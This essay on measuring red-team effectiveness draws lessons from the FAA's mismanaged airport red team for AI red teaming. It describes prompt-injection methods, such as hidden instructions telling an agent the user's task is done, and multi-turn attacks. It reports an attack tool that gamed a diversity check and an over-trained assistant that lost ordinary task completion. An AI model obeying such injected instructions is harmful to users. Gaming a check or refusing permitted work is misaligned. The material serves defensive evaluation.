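The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a red team in 1990, after the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103. Its four to eight members tried to get past security at airports in the United States and abroad. The FAA's field offices also tested bag screeners, but their rules were meant to be fair to the airlines, so they put the mock bomb in an uncluttered bag where the X-ray operator could easily see it. The red team hid its mock bombs among other objects, as a terrorist would.

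The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2002), which investigated the programme after the attacks of September 2001, found that the red team had reported high failure rates for as long as it existed. In a letter to the president, the U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003) described the team's 1996 tests of checked baggage in Frankfurt. The team planned 60 tests, but screeners missed the mock bomb in each of the first 13 bags, so the FAA paused the tests to let the US airlines improve. A few months later the screeners missed another 18, and the FAA ended the project. If screeners had caught one bomb in ten on average, the chance of missing all 31 would have been less than 4%.

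The red team's reports went to FAA headquarters, which passed summaries to the field offices. Headquarters also wrote to airlines demanding corrections, but it typically didn't send the field offices copies of these letters or track whether anyone fixed the problems. The red team generally wasn't responsible for returning to check, though it did go back to some airports. The FAA also considered the findings unsuitable for legal enforcement, because the team's realistic methods went beyond the criteria that screening companies knew in advance.

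Bogdan Dzakovic, a former member of the team, alleged that managers had deliberately suppressed the results. He told the commission that investigated the September 2001 attacks that the team had breached security "up to 90% of the time". The inspector general found no evidence of deliberate suppression. One of Dzakovic's complaints was that his manager had begun warning local FAA officials before tests of explosives detection machines. The manager explained that testers kept finding the machines out of service, and recorded failure rates were slightly higher after the warnings began.

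The inspector general found that hardly anyone told the testers what happened to their findings. After the Frankfurt tests, an FAA manager used X-ray pictures of the test bags to train screeners, and the FAA wanted the results partly to persuade Congress to pay for better machines. The red team heard nothing about the follow-up, and Dzakovic concluded that there had been none.

The FAA wasted much of a good red team's work, apparently without anyone intending to. The inspector general wrote of "programmatic weaknesses", while the Special Counsel called the programme "grossly mismanaged" and a danger to public safety. Admiral James Loy, who ran the agency that took over airport security, said that the old system sent reports to headquarters "that were never acted upon", according to a press release from the U.S. Office of Special Counsel. That is slightly overstated, since the FAA did send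 letters and impose fines. But when the inspector general's own staff ran covert tests after September 2001, they also found an alarming number of failures.

### Counts that mislead

The number of successful attacks is a poor measure of a red team's work. The FAA's red team would have been outstanding by that measure, and AI red teams can reach far higher counts because software can write thousands of attacks in a day.

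In *PIPETTE* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues tested whether a larger collection of attacks leads to a better defence. They used two automated tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, to attack AI agents with prompt injection in 560 practice tasks. They collected every injection that worked and trained the agents to resist them. They then tested the retrained agents against three unfamiliar kinds of attack in 40 tasks from a different set, and counted how many tasks the most successful kind hijacked.

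Against a small model called Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke into 69% of the practice tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer broke into 33% and collected 4,282. The agent that had trained on the larger collection did much worse:

| Model and training method | Tasks hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks | Tasks hijacked after training on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
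| Qwen3-4B, imitating correct behaviour | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, imitating correct behaviour | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but only the first gap is large. The others are one or two tasks, and on the Llama model the two collections were nearly the same size (1,783 and 1,671 attacks), so those comparisons provide little evidence about the effect of size. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, adds that He and colleagues chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them, which makes every rate look high. The experiment is good evidence that more attacks don't guarantee a better defence, but it doesn't show that larger collections are usually worse.

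The likely explanation is that once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it tends to use that trick everywhere. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that the tool passed such a check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

To measure repetition, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each working attack diverted the agent. They reduced the descriptions to a set of recurring techniques and scored, from 0 to 1, how well this set explained attacks from another source. The score should rise if a tool keeps discovering techniques. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the first two of nine stages. PIPETTE, their own tool, is rewarded when a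 working attack uses a new technique, and its score reached about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama. The comparison favours PIPETTE, because its reward relies on the same kind of score, and AI models do the grading.

Other researchers have also begun to report variety. *AutoPI* (2026) treats the range of techniques as a result in its own right, whereas most earlier prompt injection tools were designed for success rate and efficiency. A company can do a simple check of variety by hand. If 380 of the 400 hidden instructions that fooled its email assistant claimed that the user's task was finished, the red team has found one technique and a few others, and should say so in its report.

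A low success rate for attackers can mislead too, because an assistant that refuses to do anything is very hard to hijack. When He and colleagues trained the Llama model to imitate correct behaviour, the number of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 39 of 97 to 15 or 16. Any report that attacks succeed less often should also state how much of its normal work the assistant still does.

The form of the test can even change which model looks safest. Cisco tried both single messages and longer conversations on 15 models. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives these success rates for two of them:

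| Model | Single messages | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% |

Grok does best in the first column and Nova in the second, so a buyer who saw only one column would choose based on which one it was. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode cut its conversation figure to 43.5%, so a test report also needs to state the exact settings. Cisco sells security products and tested the models without the products around them, but a buyer can check both points with its own assistant. Amy Chang of Cisco told Help Net Security that real attackers don't stop at the first refusal (*Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, 2026).

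An old test can also become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models already score near the maximum on commonly used robustness tests, so these tests can hardly distinguish one good model from another. If the email assistant scores 99% on a test that every recent model passes, its managers learn very little from the result.

### Four better measures

Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming becomes merely for show unless the organisation tracks findings, ranks them by risk, repairs them and verifies the repairs. Four measures cover most of these steps. The case for the measures comes from reasoning and from failures like the FAA's, rather than from a comparison of teams with good and bad scores.

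Time to fix should run from the day the red team reports a finding to the day a retest passes. Stopping the clock when an engineer closes the ticket rewards quick repairs that don't work. Open findings have to count as well. Suppose a company fixed six of its ten serious findings, after 5, 8, 10, 12, 15 and 20 days, and the other four are still open after 90. The average for the fixed ones is under 12 days, although 40% of the serious findings have been open for three months. The share still open after 30 and 90 days is a less misleading measure.

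Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that an organisation needn't address every risk its red team finds. The organisation should count accepted risks separately from fixed ones, or a product owner could reduce the recorded time to fix to zero by accepting every risk.

The retest pass rate is the share of repairs that hold when the red team attacks again. If only 60% hold, the engineers are probably fixing symptoms rather than causes. A rate of 100% could mean that the repairs are good, or that the testers only repeated the original attack once. The testers should therefore record how many tries and variations each retest included, and check that the repair hasn't caused new problems.

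The company can measure detection by dividing an attack into steps. The theft of a contract through the email assistant might have eight steps, from the first login to the contract's arrival outside the company. Suppose seven steps left a record, four raised an alert, and one led somebody to act before the contract left. The last number matters most, because one early alert that someone acts on is more useful than four that arrive too late. A red team can raise the share of steps detected by choosing ones that are easier to notice, so the company should compare exercises that use the same list of steps.

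The FAA used an automated test of this kind called Threat Image Projection. The software displayed pictures of fictional weapons on X-ray monitors to keep screeners alert and measure how many they caught. Early versions sometimes showed a picture when there was no bag in the machine, and they showed the pictures at set intervals, so screeners could predict them. Analysts will also learn to predict simulated alerts that arrive on a fixed schedule, and their scores will then overstate how well they catch real attacks. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General considered the software a useful addition but no substitute for covert tests with realistic objects.

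The fourth measure is how many launches the red team's findings changed or delayed. A team that has tested 30 products in two years without changing any of them has either tested unusually well-built products or has no influence. The record should include features that product teams removed and permissions they reduced because of a finding, since a good finding at the design stage may prevent a delay. It should also include findings that a manager overruled, with the manager's name and reasons.

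None of these measures should determine anyone's bonus. A red team paid for each delayed launch would soon find reasons to delay launches, and engineers paid for fast repairs would argue that difficult flaws weren't serious.

### Estimating what both teams missed

All four measures concern flaws that somebody has found. A company with two red teams can also roughly estimate how many flaws neither team has found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch has marks.

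Suppose the two teams search the email assistant separately. The security red team finds 20 flaws and the AI red team finds 15, with 10 flaws on both lists. The security red team has therefore found 10 of the AI red team's 15, or two thirds. If it has found two thirds of all the flaws too, its 20 findings imply a total of 30. For two teams that find a and b flaws, with m in common, the estimate is:

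total = a × b / m = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the teams know of 20 + 15 - 10 = 25 different flaws, so about 5 remain. The answer depends heavily on the overlap:

| Flaws on both lists | Estimated total | Known flaws | Estimated remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37.5 | 27 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| 12 | 25 | 23 | 2 |

Somebody has to decide whether "hidden instruction in an email" and "hidden instruction in an attachment" are the same flaw, and two such decisions can double the estimate or more than halve it. The teams must also write their lists before they discuss their findings. If they talk first, their lists overlap more and the estimated number of undiscovered flaws falls, even though the assistant is no safer.

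The formula assumes that flaws found by one team are no easier for the other team to find than the rest. Shared blind spots break this assumption and make the estimate too low. Suppose both teams overlook the company calendar, which has another 20 flaws. The teams still find 20 and 15 flaws with 10 in common, so the formula gives 30. The real total is 50, so 25 flaws remain instead of 5, and the teams couldn't detect the error from their lists.

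Differences in how hard flaws are to find have a milder effect in the same direction. In the earlier example, where half of 100 flaws were easy to find and half were hard, two teams that never spoke to each other would together find 87. The formula would predict that about 5 flaws remained, but the actual number would be 13.

Differences in the teams' skills push the estimate the other way, making it too high. In the earlier example with 40 software flaws, 40 model flaws and 20 combined ones, each team found 46 and the average overlap was 14.6. The formula gives a total of about 145, but there are 100. The company can correct for this by estimating each kind of flaw separately, but this fails for the combined flaws because the two teams would usually find none in common, and the formula would then divide by zero.

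The estimate is therefore most useful as a warning. If two similar teams work separately and the formula gives a high estimate of the flaws that remain, the company should keep looking. It should treat a low estimate as a minimum.

### Checks by outsiders

A company that calculates all its own measures can still deceive itself or its customers. Outsiders can help, but what they are allowed to see currently varies widely from one arrangement to another.

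Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance mainly adds expertise, through its gifts to university laboratories and its network of specialists. The gifts are unrestricted, so the researchers can study even problems unrelated to Microsoft's products. Siva Kumar doesn't specify which systems or records either group may see, or whether the specialists may publish what they find. The alliance could greatly improve Microsoft's tests without informing outsiders whether Microsoft repairs the flaws.

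Evaluators embedded in a company could see more. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting third-party evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. Someone who stays for months can follow a reported finding until it is fixed and notice when a manager narrows a test before a launch. Staying longer can also bring better access, as it did for METR's investigators at OpenAI.

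But a pledge doesn't settle whether the evaluators may choose which records to read, interview the staff who were on call, or publish without the company's approval. The evaluators also can't see events the company never recorded. Over time they may become so close to the developers that they overlook the same things, as some testers in China did. Rotating the evaluators would help.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor of internal controls usually reads a company's policies and samples its records to check whether staff follow the policies. Such an audit might well have caught the FAA's failure to track repairs. It probably wouldn't reveal that a red team had spent a year rewording one attack,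 unless the auditor knew enough to ask about it.

An advantage of a law that requires audits, such as Illinois's, is that a company can't withdraw if it dislikes the findings. How much an audit reveals depends on whether the auditor may read raw test records or only summaries, and on who receives the full report. Like a yearly test, an audit can be out of date by the time the report appears.

The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, though companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most advanced models should let qualified outsiders evaluate those models, with some exceptions, such as when the developer can't find suitable evaluators. These outsiders test how a model behaves but may not see the developer's security operations or its list of unrepaired flaws.

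Most of these checks concern the companies that develop advanced models, so they reveal little about the email assistant. The company that uses the assistant can buy a cheaper check. Suppose its records show 60 repaired findings, and an outside tester picks ten at random and attacks them again. If 12 of the 60 repairs don't work, there is a better than 90% chance that the sample includes at least one failed repair. The tester has to choose the ten, because a manager might choose the repairs most likely to pass.

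### Questions for an assessment

Someone who has a day to judge a company's red teams could start with these questions:

| Question | Evidence to ask for | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Do tests start early enough to change a design? | First test date and planned release date for the last five products | Every test began in the final two weeks |
| Who can narrow or stop a test? | The rules of engagement and a list of refused requests | A manager has asked testers to go easy on the blue team |
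| Do the attacks vary? | Findings grouped by technique and root cause | A huge total with no breakdown |
| Does anyone fix serious findings? | The owner and age of every finding, including open ones | Averages that leave out open findings, or testers who never hear what happened |
| Do the repairs last? | Retest records with the number of tries and variations | Only the engineers who made a repair have tested it |
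| Do defenders act in time? | The red team's log beside the defenders' own timeline | The company counts an alert as a success although the contract had already gone |
| Does the second team add anything? | Each team's list from before they compared notes | Nearly identical lists, or one shared diagram of the system |
| Have findings changed a launch? | Decisions that managers changed, delayed or overruled, with names | No changes in two years |
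| Can the teams help in an incident tonight? | The on-call list and the result of the last unannounced call | Nobody answers, or the person who answers has no access to the logs |
| Can testers go over their manager's head? | Notes from the red team leaders' meetings with the audit committee | Every report goes through the head of the product |
| Has an outsider checked? | The contract's terms on access and redaction, and a random sample of retests | The company chose all the evidence |
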